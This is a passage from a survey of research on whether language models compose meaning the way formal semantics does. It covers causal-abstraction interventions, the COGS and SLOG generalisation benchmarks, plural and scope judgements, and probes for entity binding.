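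Their experiments confirmed that this can happen. They used short stories in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible translation, swaps produced the predicted answer every time, even in untrained networks with random weights. With linear translations, such as rotations, the accuracy roughly followed the network's real ability. The dilemma in the title is that flexible translations can seem to find structure in a network that has learned nothing, while linear ones may miss structure that is there, because nobody has shown that networks encode everything linearly.

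The flexible translations also failed on stories with names that had not occurred in training. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this kind of failure. They accept the proof, and even that the networks implement the procedures in a minimal sense, because the translations let researchers control the networks as predicted. But people want explanations that predict what a network will do in untried cases, and a contrived translation is unlikely to provide one.

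Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a good translation between a model's internal states and the steps of a procedure can predict when the model will answer unusual questions correctly. They swapped internal states to locate the steps on ordinary questions, such as whether an item costs between two amounts in dollars. They then made the questions unusual, for instance by changing the dollar sign to a lira sign, and checked whether the same steps still occurred. This check predicted which answers would be right better than earlier methods did, by about 14% on a standard measure. It is the best reply so far to the objection that a translation may merely fit the original questions, because such a translation would not be expected to predict anything about the new ones.

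*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, proposed using linguistic theory to decide beforehand which procedures to look for. This shortens the list of candidates, but a bad translation could still make one of them fit.

A linear search, at least, can fail to find structure in a language model, so its positive results are stronger evidence. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search in two versions of a model for the carry in four-digit addition, the 1 that passes to the next column. Swapping the candidate representation of the carry between the problems in 64 new pairs produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

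### Swaps that create a connection

A positive result from a linear search can still be wrong. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a network that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but never uses this when choosing between "is" and "are". To see how a swap can mislead, let a state consist of two numbers. One records gender and has no effect on anything later. The other determines the verb, which is "are" if the number is positive and "is" if it is negative. With invented values, the states are

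"The man next to the counter": (−1, −0.5)

"The woman next to the counter": (1, −0.5).

Both sentences correctly continue with "is". Now swap along the diagonal, halfway between the two axes. The states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). Swapping from "woman" into "man" therefore gives

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5),

and the network continues with "are". Someone who looked only at the swap would conclude that the network uses plural verbs after feminine subjects. In fact, the swap has joined a number that the network ignores to one that it uses.

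The researchers produced this effect in a real language model, Pythia, using a linear translation slightly more flexible than a rotation. Nobody would believe in a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, so this case is harmless. The carry in two-digit addition is more worrying because it is a plausible step. In Meta's Llama 3.1, they found a swap that changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as if it had removed the carry. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the translation used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model was not using those dimensions to add, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

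Plotting the states is another check. For real subject-verb agreement, the states for sentences with plural subjects were already in the region where the network prefers plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the states for all ordinary sentences were in a neutral region, and only the swap moved them out of it.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examines how far a match extends by swapping states in both directions between every pair of inputs in a sample, then sorting the inputs into those that the procedure explains and those it does not. Sorting the inputs is more informative than an average, because a score of 80% could mean that the procedure works for most inputs and not at all for the rest.

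### What would count against the hypothesis

A defender of the implicit formalism can explain away almost any single failure. Perhaps the state is in another layer, or a more flexible translation would find it. If there is no limit to such excuses, nothing counts against the hypothesis. Researchers therefore have to settle the procedure, the permitted translations and the test questions before they see the results. Under those conditions, the following would count against it:

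- The network answers questions about Amber's parent and about Bryan's friend correctly but cannot combine them in a new world, even when the notation is familiar.
- The state for "Dana's parent" works when it comes from another question about a friend but not when it comes from a question about an enemy.
- Swaps work only for the names or sentences that researchers used to find the state.
- The network answers just as well after researchers delete the state.
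- The network treats the two readings of "Every student read a book" differently, but swapping the state that supposedly holds the reading never changes its answers.

Any of these results would count against the particular procedure being tested, but a different structured procedure might still fit. The hypothesis as a whole would be in serious doubt if the reasonable candidates kept failing and a simpler account, such as a list of remembered associations, better predicted the network's answers, including its mistakes.

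| Evidence | What it licenses | Known failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to familiar kinds of question | The network can do the task in these cases | Memorised answers | Randomly generated worlds |
| Correct answers to new combinations | Behavioural systematicity, at the level the test requires | Shortcuts, or a test that is easier than it looks | Arbitrary symbols, and control over what the network saw in training |
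| An accurate probe | The states contain information about the property | The probe memorises labels, or the network does not use the information | Control tasks, followed by interventions |
| Successful swaps | Changing this state changes the answer as predicted | The swap copies a finished answer or creates a connection that the network does not use | Swaps between different kinds of question, deletion of the state, and plots of ordinary states |
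| A match with a whole procedure | The network implements the procedure, relative to a translation | A flexible enough translation fits almost any procedure | Restrictions fixed in advance, and predictions about new kinds of input |

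## Do language models interpret new combinations of words correctly?

Researchers who train a small network from scratch control what it sees, so they know which combinations are new to it. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wrote a grammar for a fragment of English and used it to generate 24,155 training examples, nearly all of them sentences paired with logical forms. From these, a network has to learn to translate sentences it has not met. In the test's notation, "A student read a book" becomes

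student(x₁) AND read.agent(x₂, x₁) AND read.theme(x₂, x₄) AND book(x₄)

Here x₂ is a reading event with an agent and a theme, much as in Boxer's output. The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. The notation can only join such statements with AND and cannot express "for every", so the test does not cover "Every student read a book".

Kim and Linzen left deliberate gaps in the training examples and filled them in the test:

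| What is new | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| A noun's position | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Using a word first met alone | shark | A shark examined the child. |
| A verb's pattern | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| A modifier's position | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Depth of nesting | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

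There are 21 such cases, each with 1,000 test sentences. Networks with about 10 million weights correctly translated 96–99% of new sentences that had no gaps to fill, but only 16–35% of the sentences in the 21 cases. Retraining the same kind of network from different random starting weights typically changed its score on the 21 cases by six to eight percentage points.

Eighteen of the cases only put a familiar word into a familiar structure, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes as filling fixed templates. The other three require a new structure. T5, an early Google language model already trained on a lot of text, got 97% of the word cases right but none of the sentences like "The cake on the table burned".

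### Hard formulas

Part of the difficulty came from the notation. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, rewrote the formulas without changing their meanings and trained similar networks on them. The original notation writes each variable as an x, an underscore and a number. When they deleted the x and the underscore, one network's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on sentences like "The child helped Paula", where "Paula" had occurred only by itself in training. In the training formulas, a comma comes before an x almost 45,000 times but before "Emma", the most common name, only about 4,300 times. The network had apparently learned to put an x after a comma, even where a name belonged.

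The numbers in the formulas caused more trouble, because deeply nested sentences are long and their formulas contain numbers that were absent from the network's training data. Wu, Manning and Potts joined existing training examples into longer ones, which added high numbers without adding deeper nesting. Their networks then handled new depths of nesting better than any previously published system.

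Scores on sentences with modified subjects, such as "The cake on the table burned", rose from 0% to 83% for one type of network and 89% for another when the researchers added training sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". But the added sentences also show that subjects can have modifiers, which is part of what the test was supposed to measure. When the added phrases had their own symbol in the formulas, instead of sharing one with phrases like "on the table", the scores were only 25% and 55%.

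Wu, Manning and Potts also question whether this case was fair. A learner who has seen modifiers only on objects may reasonably conclude that subjects do not take them, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently. Their revised test, ReCOGS, assigns numbers at random and accepts any formula that differs from the expected one only in its numbering or order. The networks no longer scored zero on any case, but they still got only 4.5% and 13.4% of the modified subjects right, so the notation explains only part of the failure.

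An earlier attempt to simplify the formulas removed the variables altogether, and scores rose sharply. But its formula for "A zebra needs to walk" meant that a zebra needs some zebra to walk, not necessarily itself.

### What kind of system succeeds on SLOG

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) tests 17 kinds of new sentence structure, including questions and relative clauses, in place of the few in COGS. T5 and LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model, each got about 40% right. AM-Parser, the best system at the time, got 71%. It uses a neural network only to assign each word a type, then combines the types with hand-written rules.

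In July 2026 a system of the same general design reached 90.7%. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, used the categories of combinatory categorial grammar, so that "chased" has the same category, (S\NP)/NP, as "borders" had in Zettlemoyer and Collins's program. Wei's system works in four steps:

1. An existing language network turns the words into vectors.
2. A small trained component assigns each content word one of 26 categories.
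3. Fixed rules combine neighbouring categories until they form a sentence.
4. A fixed procedure reads off who did what to whom.

Unlike these categories, AM-Parser's rules do not record which side of a word its partners are on, because their designers made them for graphs like AMR's, where word order does not matter. AM-Parser's network therefore has to learn separate labels for "beside a car" after an object and after a subject. Wei's system uses one category for both, so its network does not have to learn anything new to handle "The cat beside a car was chased."

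These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| New structure | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Wei, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the subject ("Who chased the cat?") | 98.1 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 91.9 |
| Phrases like "in the box" nested 5 to 12 deep | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| "Noah knew that Emma said that …", 5 to 12 deep | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 64.8 |
| Clauses in the middle of other clauses, 5 to 12 deep | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
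| Phrases modifying a subject ("the cat beside a car was …") | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Relative clauses modifying a subject ("a cake that Liam found was …") | 0.2 | 29.5 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| All 17 kinds | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 90.7 |

Much of the gain came from replacing BERT, the network in the first step, with a stronger one. With BERT, Wei's system scored 75.9%, beating AM-Parser on all five kinds that move a modifier or a gap to a new position and losing on all six that only add depth. This fits Wei's explanation, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

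The system's rules of composition were built in, so it does not show that a network can acquire such rules from examples. Wei added four of its categories for the relative clauses and questions in SLOG. The result supports Montague's way of building meanings more than it supports an implicit formalism.

Wei had tried in April to do without hand-written rules of combination. In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), a small network learns from examples how to repeatedly update its state for each word by looking at the word's immediate neighbours. It scored 67.3%, and got all or nearly all sentences right in 11 of the 17 kinds. The network still relied on the grammar indirectly, because it was trained to reproduce a sequence of categories that the grammar supplied.

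Wei's analysis of the errors shows that the network's score of 41.4% on questions containing modified noun phrases combines complete success on one type of question with complete failure on another. The network got all 414 questions about the subject right, such as "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", and all 586 questions about an object wrong, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?" Asking about an object leaves the verb without a noun phrase on its right, which never happened in training.

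The scores for T5 and LLaMA are from 2023, and Wei compares his systems with no later language model. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) first trained T5 to rearrange sentences, which raised its accuracy on the most deeply embedded clauses by 8 or 14 points, depending on the method. For current language models, the bigger problem is that the test no longer measures what it was designed to. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) call tests like COGS a poor fit for these models, because their training text probably covers such fragments of English. Text from a large part of the web includes "The cake on the table" as a subject many times.

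### Questions built from known parts

One way round this is to give the language model the parts and ask it to combine them. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, did this with questions to DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. They showed language models how to translate two questions into database queries:

- Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?
- Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?

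The language model then had to translate the second question with "and parent of Malia Obama" added at the end. The two examples contained everything needed to do this. Of the three sets of questions, the easiest had examples containing up to three quarters of the larger question, and the hardest only a quarter. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both errors and omissions, the scores from easiest to hardest were 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09. Even when the prompt contained every part, scores on the easiest set did not exceed 0.57.

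The results are poor, but ambiguity in the questions may be part of the reason. The combined question can mean the spouse of someone who is both Robinson's child and Malia's parent, or someone who is Malia's parent and is married to Robinson's child. Both descriptions fit Barack Obama, but they correspond to different queries. Such ambiguities are more likely in longer questions, and designers of controlled languages take care to remove them.

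### Writing the formula and finding the person

The small worlds of Evelo and colleagues contain no such ambiguity, since "Amber's parent's friend" has only one meaning. The researchers tested five language models from 2024 and early 2025 on two tasks, naming the person and writing the formula, friend(parent(amber)). The phrases contained two to five relations, in English or in arbitrary symbols, which made 1,280 questions for each language model. Every prompt listed the facts and included a worked example. Thirty-two people did the same tasks, using only phrases with two relations.

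The language models wrote 95.0% of the formulas correctly but named the right person only 79.8% of the time. People were better at naming the right person (82.8%) than at writing the formula (71.1%). Evelo and colleagues conclude that language models are good at translating, which is what writing a formula is, but may lack the connection to the world that people acquire by living in it.

These averages mix short and long phrases for the language models but not for people. Separating the conditions gives a different picture:

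| Answer | Names and relations | People, two relations | Language models, two relations | Language models, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | English | 89.1% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Formula | Symbols | 53.1% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Person | English | 84.4% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Person | Symbols | 81.3% | 84.0% | 66.1% |

On phrases of the same length, the language models did better than people in all four conditions. People did worse with formulas overall only because of the symbols. They had trouble writing something like x(k(h)), as anyone might on a first attempt, but in English they did at least as well with formulas as with persons. The language models were weak in one condition, which combined symbols with finding the person.

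That condition also requires the most steps. To answer a question about five relations, the system has to find the symbol for each word, then look up the relations one at a time, each starting from the person found in the previous lookup. A system that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time gets the final answer right only about 77% of the time. Writing an English formula requires no lookups, only rearranging the question.

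Two of the five systems can be used to test this explanation. Qwen2.5 is an ordinary language model, and DeepSeek trained a version of it further to reason step by step. On questions about two relations in symbols, both named the right person more than 80% of the time. With five relations, Qwen2.5 fell to 25%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six people, while the reasoning version got 77.5%. Reasoning in steps gave the system no new contact with the world, yet it removed most of the difference.

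GPT-4.1's results are further evidence that missing reference does not explain the failures. In English it found the right person in 97.5–100% of cases at every length. If language models could not connect "Amber's parent" to an individual, they should have failed in English too. The individuals in these worlds are only names in a text, so the test cannot show whether a system's words refer to anything outside the text. It does show that the language models combined relations correctly in worlds that were new to them. This is better behavioural evidence for compositionality than COGS could give, although nobody has yet shown with these tasks whether the language models reuse an internal state for "Amber's parent".

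### When a sentence is neither true nor false

Evelo and colleagues used phrases whose interpretation is uncontroversial. In other cases, ordinary words combine in a way that classical logic does not describe. Suppose that five patients took a drug, and three of them improved. "The patients improved" is not true, because two did not. "The patients didn't improve" is not true either, because three did. Linguists who study this gap give "the patients improved" three possible values:

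- true, if every patient improved
- false, if none did
- neither, if some did and some did not.

Adding "all" removes the truth-value gap, so "All the patients improved" is false and "Not all the patients improved" is true. Montague's PTQ had neither plurals nor a third truth value, so it could not express the difference.

In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test of 1,000 items. Each of 100 situations appears with ten combinations of context and sentence, and the language model has to answer "True", "False" or "Neither". They tested seven open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which were far behind the best models when the study appeared in October 2026.

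The language models tested got at least 96% right on "all" and 99% on "not all", and nearly everything right when the whole group was alike. They did much worse on "The patients improved" when some patients had improved and others had not. In these mixed situations, the correct answer for both the sentence and its negation is "Neither" true nor false. The models gave that answer to both in only 5% of mixed situations on average, and the best model did so in 15%. They judged the negated sentence false 84% of the time. Telling them the rule for plurals had erratic effects. Yi-1.5 went from recognising the gap between true and false in 1% of situations to 56%, but Llama 3.1 got worse and called both sentences false 99% of the time.

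In their explanations, the language models paraphrased "The patients improved" as saying that all the patients improved, and "The patients didn't improve" as saying that none did. These paraphrases correctly state when each sentence is true, but the models missed that a sentence can fail to be true without being false. Someone who relies on a language model to check a medical summary might see it label "The patients didn't improve" as false and conclude that the patients improved.

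The result is less damaging as evidence about the composition of meaning. In a 2015 experiment in which people could only accept or reject a sentence, 23 of 25 adults rejected both the positive and the negative sentence about a mixed group. By that standard, the language models passed in 61–97% of situations. They failed only when they had to distinguish two reasons for rejecting a sentence, a distinction that inference training datasets seldom include.

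### One tree or several

Choosing between the readings of "Every student read a book" also requires a judgement about what people mean. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) collected almost 1,000 similarly ambiguous sentences and tested language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Several models responded to the ambiguity much as people did, and in some cases a model chose people's preferred reading more than 90% of the time.

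*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) covers Chinese as well as English. Many linguists think that Chinese allows only the reading that follows word order. Each test sentence followed one of two short stories. For "Every child climbed a tree", the children climbed different trees in one story and the same tree in the other. The researchers measured the probability a language model gave the sentence after each story, and took the reading that matched the story with the higher probability as the model's preferred one. They compared the results with ratings from native speakers and learners of both languages.

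Most of the language models, like people, favoured the reading of "Every child climbed a tree" on which the children climbed different trees. People read "A child climbed every tree" as meaning that one child climbed all the trees, but several of the models assigned the sentence a significantly higher probability after a story in which different children climbed them. None assigned it a significantly higher probability after a story in which one child climbed them all. People rate the reading that reverses the word order as less likely in Chinese than in English, and only the two versions of BERT matched this difference.

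"A child climbed every tree" is a better test than "Every child climbed a tree". As with the students and their book, the same-tree reading entails the other one, so "Every child climbed a tree" is true after both stories, and a system can accept it without considering the same-tree reading. "A child climbed every tree" is false on the word-order reading if no single child climbed them all, so a reader has to reverse the scope to accept it after that story. But the probability of a sentence also depends on the preceding words, and a story that follows the trees one by one might raise it simply by making "every tree" a likely phrase.

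Fang and colleagues also tested only BERT, GPT-2 and a LLaMA with 7 billion weights, all older or weaker than the GPT-4 that Kamath and colleagues had tested a year earlier. The result from Fang and colleagues is a fair description of small early language models but weak evidence about those of late 2026.

### Trenchcoats and turncoats

Outputs can also be a poor guide to what a network has worked out. Dhar and colleagues gave language models three tasks about adjectives and compounds:

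- **Adding an adjective.** "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not entail "The thief was arrested".
- **Changing the noun.** A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Montague's treatment of "big flea" deals with the same contrast.
- **Recognising a false part.** A trenchcoat is a coat, while a turncoat is not.

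They tested three versions of each of four families of open language models: a basic version, one trained further to follow instructions, and a larger one. The outputs varied widely. On the first task, the basic Qwen2.5-Coder scored 78 out of 100, the instruction-trained version 21, and the larger version 13. On the second task, no version scored above 43.

The internal states were much more stable. Dhar and colleagues trained linear probes on them for the first two tasks and compared vectors directly for the third. Results were above chance for every language model and were usually best in the middle layers for the first two tasks. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the language models encode how the words combine but do not reliably use this information in their answers.

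That may be right, but two things weaken the contrast. Five of the twelve versions scored exactly 33.33 on the second task, which is the score a system gets by always giving the same answer when half the correct answers are yes and half are no. Some of the language models were probably not really answering the questions, so asking them differently could have changed the outcome. The researchers also compared the probes with a random baseline instead of using the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang recommend, and they acknowledge that they did not change any internal state to see whether the answers changed. All the language models came from families that newer ones had replaced by March 2026.

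### Is a rule the right standard?

Most of these tests check whether a language model follows a rule. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) object that people do not follow such rules either. They argue that speakers learn a very large network of constructions, which are pairings of a form with a use. Constructions include words, idioms and patterns with open slots, such as "X is the new Y". No grammatical category captures the restrictions on what can fill these slots. "50 is the new 40" makes sense, "103 is the new 101" hardly does, and "Orange is the new black" does not mean that black is the old orange.

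They find the same problem in the tests. An earlier test relied on the assumption that anyone who learns a new verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". But "think twice" means to hesitate, and "work twice as hard" doesn't mean to work on two occasions. COGS requires a network that has seen "Jane shipped the cake to John" to interpret "Jane shipped John the cake". But English speakers extend this pattern only to some verbs. They say "She told them something" but avoid "She proclaimed them something" and "Explain him the problem". In tests of inference, "The boy is depressed" and "The boy is not depressed" count as a contradiction, but a listener who heard both from the same person would probably look for a sense in which both are true.

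Weissweiler and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model's failure to follow a rule may be a sign that it has learned English as people use it. They recommend using natural sentences, having people check them, varying the context, and asking how language models generalise, since it is now clear that they do.

The objection is strongest against the verb patterns in COGS, where speakers' own choices depend on the verb. It has less force where people agree on the answer. Everyone who understands "Amber's parent" and "friend" takes "Amber's parent's friend" to mean the friend of that parent. Weissweiler and colleagues can accept this, because they allow for constructions that behave like rules as a limiting case. The objection does not apply to the tests of plurals and scope, which use people's judgements as the standard. In those tests, small language models depart from people's judgements.

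People cannot follow the rule when clauses are deeply nested. SLOG includes clauses embedded up to 12 deep in the middle of other clauses, but most readers lose track of "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped", which has only two embedded clauses. A language model that fails at depth 12 is like a person in that respect, unlike Wei's system and AM-Parser.

Whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. A language model could understand English as well as people do without following exact rules, in which case these tests would underestimate it. But the claim that it contains an implicit formalism is a claim about rules. If its interpretation of a phrase depends on which words fill the slots, or fails beyond a certain depth of nesting, then either its rules are not like Montague's or something else limits how far it can apply them. People may be no different, and linguists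 usually attribute our trouble with the sentence about the mouse and the cat to limited memory. A defender of the implicit formalism can explain a network's failures the same way, but then has to find the rules inside it.

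## What structure has been found inside language models?

The first structure that researchers reported inside language networks was grammatical. In 2019 John Hewitt, co-inventor of the control tasks with random labels, and Christopher Manning looked for sentence trees in the vectors of ELMo and BERT. In "Every student read a book", "student" and "book" depend on "read", "every" depends on "student", and "a" depends on "book". The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "every" is one link from "student", three from "book" and four from "a". Hewitt and Manning trained a linear probe, a matrix B, so that for the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of any two words

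‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between word i and word j.

Joining the words that come out closest gives a tree for a new sentence. These trees matched linguists' trees much better than simple baselines did. But the test sentence has the same tree on both readings, so even a perfect tree does not show whether the network distinguishes the two readings.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether a network's internal states represent the situation a text describes. Some texts listed the contents of several beakers, for example that the third had four units of blue, and then gave instructions such as "Drain 2 from beaker 3". A probe compared candidate statements, such as "the third beaker has 2 blue", with the network's state at the words that first introduced the beaker, and picked the best match. In two early networks,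 BART and T5, those states carried information about the beaker's final contents. Andreas (2021) likened these states to the file cards in Heim's theory of discourse, in which a listener opens a card for each thing under discussion and updates it as the conversation continues.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested what such networks predict instead of probing them, and its results disagreed with those from probing. Either the networks did not represent the situation or they did not use that representation to make predictions. Later researchers therefore relied more on changing the networks' internal states, starting with a smaller problem.

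### Keeping Alice and Bob apart

The sentences "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome" and "Alice lives in Rome, Bob lives in Paris" mention the same people and cities but pair them differently. A reader has to keep track of which city goes with which person, which researchers call the binding problem. A formula such as LivesIn(Alice, Paris) records the pairing by putting both names inside one pair of brackets, whereas a neural network has to represent it with vectors.

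Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts that place Alice, for example, in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They proposed that the network gives both members of a pair a matching tag. The state at each word, meaning the vectors the network computes for it at successive layers, is then a sum of content and tag:

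state at "Alice" = p(Alice) + b₁

state at "France" = c(France) + d₁

state at "Bob" = p(Bob) + b₂

state at "Thailand" = c(Thailand) + d₂

Here p and c turn people and countries into vectors, b₁ and d₁ are the tags of the first pair, and b₂ and d₂ are those of the second. To answer a question about Bob, the network finds the country whose tag matches his and gives its capital.

If this is right, the contents can be changed without disturbing the tags. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the state at "France" with the state at the first country in a different text. The network then gave the new country's capital for Alice and still gave Bangkok for Bob. They also altered the network's record of word positions so that it treated the two people as having swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the pairing does not depend on which words are next to each other.

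The most direct test was to swap the tags themselves. Over many texts, the researchers subtracted the average state at the first country from the average state at the second. The contents average out, which leaves d₂ − d₁. They added this difference to the state at "France" and subtracted it from the state at "Thailand", so that France should now go with Bob. The table shows how often LLaMA, in a version with 30 billion weights, still gave the original answers:

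| Change | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length instead | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both kinds of tag restores the original pairs, and the original answers return. A change that had merely damaged the network would not restore them. The difference vectors were computed from averages of ordinary states and were not tuned to produce the predicted answers, so the intervention was less likely to create a connection that the network does not normally use.

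The tags are not specific to people and countries. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to chance (33%), and then inserted tags taken from other kinds of text. Tags from texts about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the same task. Tags from short biographies, where the facts are several words long, restored it only to 47%. The tags worked better in larger language models. In one question-answering task, the network combined the two items directly instead of using tags.

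### Reading statements off the states

If tags show what belongs together, one can use them to turn a network's states into formulas. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this for texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Their method has three steps:

1. Four probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods, examine the state at every word and report which item it stands for, if any.
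2. For each country, occupation and food, the program calculates how well its tag matches each person's tag.
3. It assigns the item to the best-matching person and writes a formula, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) or WorksAs(Samuel, cleaner).

The second step requires knowing which part of a state holds the tag. The researchers moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the network could no longer tell the pairs apart. They then calculated which small changes to a person's state and an item's state, made together, would restore the right answers. These changes lay mainly along 50 of the 5,120 directions. When they chose 50 directions with distributed alignment search instead, the program got all six facts about a pair of people right in only about 1% of the stories, and in almost none of the templates.

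They trained the probes on simple English templates and tested them on Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. The test texts included short stories that another language model wrote from the same facts, and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked Tulu 2 about each fact directly. The overlap in the table is the number of formulas that appear in both the program's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either.

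| Text | All six facts right, probes | All six right, asking | Overlap, probes | Overlap, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The Spanish results show that the network shares some representations between the two languages. The English-trained probes found the right names in 92% of the Spanish stories and the right countries in 88%, but the right foods in only 58%. This is evidence of shared vocabulary and binding, but we can infer little from it about shared grammar.

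The probes sometimes did better than the network's own answers. With "Always answer the opposite" in front of the templates, Tulu 2 gave all six facts correctly 7% of the time, but the probes still recovered them 98% of the time. The instruction evidently changed the network's answers but not its representation of the text. When people's jobs went against gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the answers but still biased, so some of the bias affects binding itself.

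### A logical model without the logic

These formulas come closer to a readable logical form than anything else extracted from a language model's states in this line of work, so it matters which part of logic they cover. In the table, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

| Statement | Formula | Can the method produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carol lives in Italy. | LivesIn(Carol, Italy) | Yes |
| Carol lives in Italy and Samuel works as a cleaner. | LivesIn(Carol, Italy) ∧ WorksAs(Samuel, cleaner) | Yes, as two formulas |
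| Carol does not live in Italy. | ¬LivesIn(Carol, Italy) | No |
| Carol lives in Italy or Japan. | LivesIn(Carol, Italy) ∨ LivesIn(Carol, Japan) | No |
| Everyone lives in Italy. | ∀x LivesIn(x, Italy) | No |

The method covers names, three relations and "and". It has no variables or quantifiers, so scope does not arise. The researchers also partly supply the relations themselves. No probe detects "lives in". In these texts a country is always where somebody lives, so the program writes LivesIn whenever it finds a country. Given "Carol has never lived in Italy", the only formula it could produce about Carol and Italy is LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The method also has trouble with three people, because the match between tags does not clearly separate the second person from the third.

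Such formulas describe who stands in which relation to whom in a logical model, like the earlier one in which Ann read only *Emma* and Ben read only *Dracula*. With suitable probes, the method might recover Read(Ann, *Emma*) and Read(Ben, *Dracula*) from a text that states these facts. But nothing in the extracted formulas corresponds to Montague's entries for "every" and "a", which determine whether "Every student read a book" is true in such a logical model.

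The tags are closer to Kamp's discourse referents. Both are markers with no content of their own that link what a text says about one thing, and Feng and colleagues found that expressions for the same person share a tag. But Kamp's theory gets the meaning of "every" from nesting structures inside one another, and tags alone do not provide nesting. Work on logical words has mostly concerned simpler logical systems. *A Implies B* (2024) analyses how language models do propositional reasoning, which connects whole statements and has no quantifiers. The formulas in Wu and colleagues' experiments with negation had no quantifiers either.

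### Twenty pairs instead of two

Feng and Steinhardt's texts had two or three pairs. Later researchers described the tags as recording whether a pair came first, second and so on, and generally held that the network retrieves an item by that position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this on nine language models with 2 to 72 billion weights, using lists of 20 groups.

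A shorter example shows how the test works. It needs two texts, each of which lists four pairs and ends with a question:

| Place in the text | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

While the network reads the first text, the researchers copy in its state at the last word of the second text, taken from a layer just before the network retrieves the answer.

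The answer after the swap depends on what the copied state contains:

| Answer | What the state contains |
|---|---|
| Jam | A position, the second pair |
| Ale | The word "Ann", which goes with ale in the first text |
| Pie | A pointer to the word "pie" |

Position, the word and the pointer all mattered. Position dominated at the beginning and end of a list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers named a neighbouring group, as if the position had become imprecise. The word and the pointer contributed more in the middle, where they picked out single groups precisely.

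A language model processes text from left to right, so its state at "Ann" cannot contain "pie", which comes later. To answer "Who loves pie?", it therefore cannot search for a person whose state mentions pie, and needs a pointer that leads back to "Ann" directly. The copied state might have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer, so the researchers repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the first text. The model did not reply "cod", because the text had no such word for the pointer to lead to. It did reply "cod" when they copied the state from one layer later, after retrieval.

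Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote the whole process as a formula. Each item i in the list gets the score

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ) + u · [i = l] + v · [i = r],

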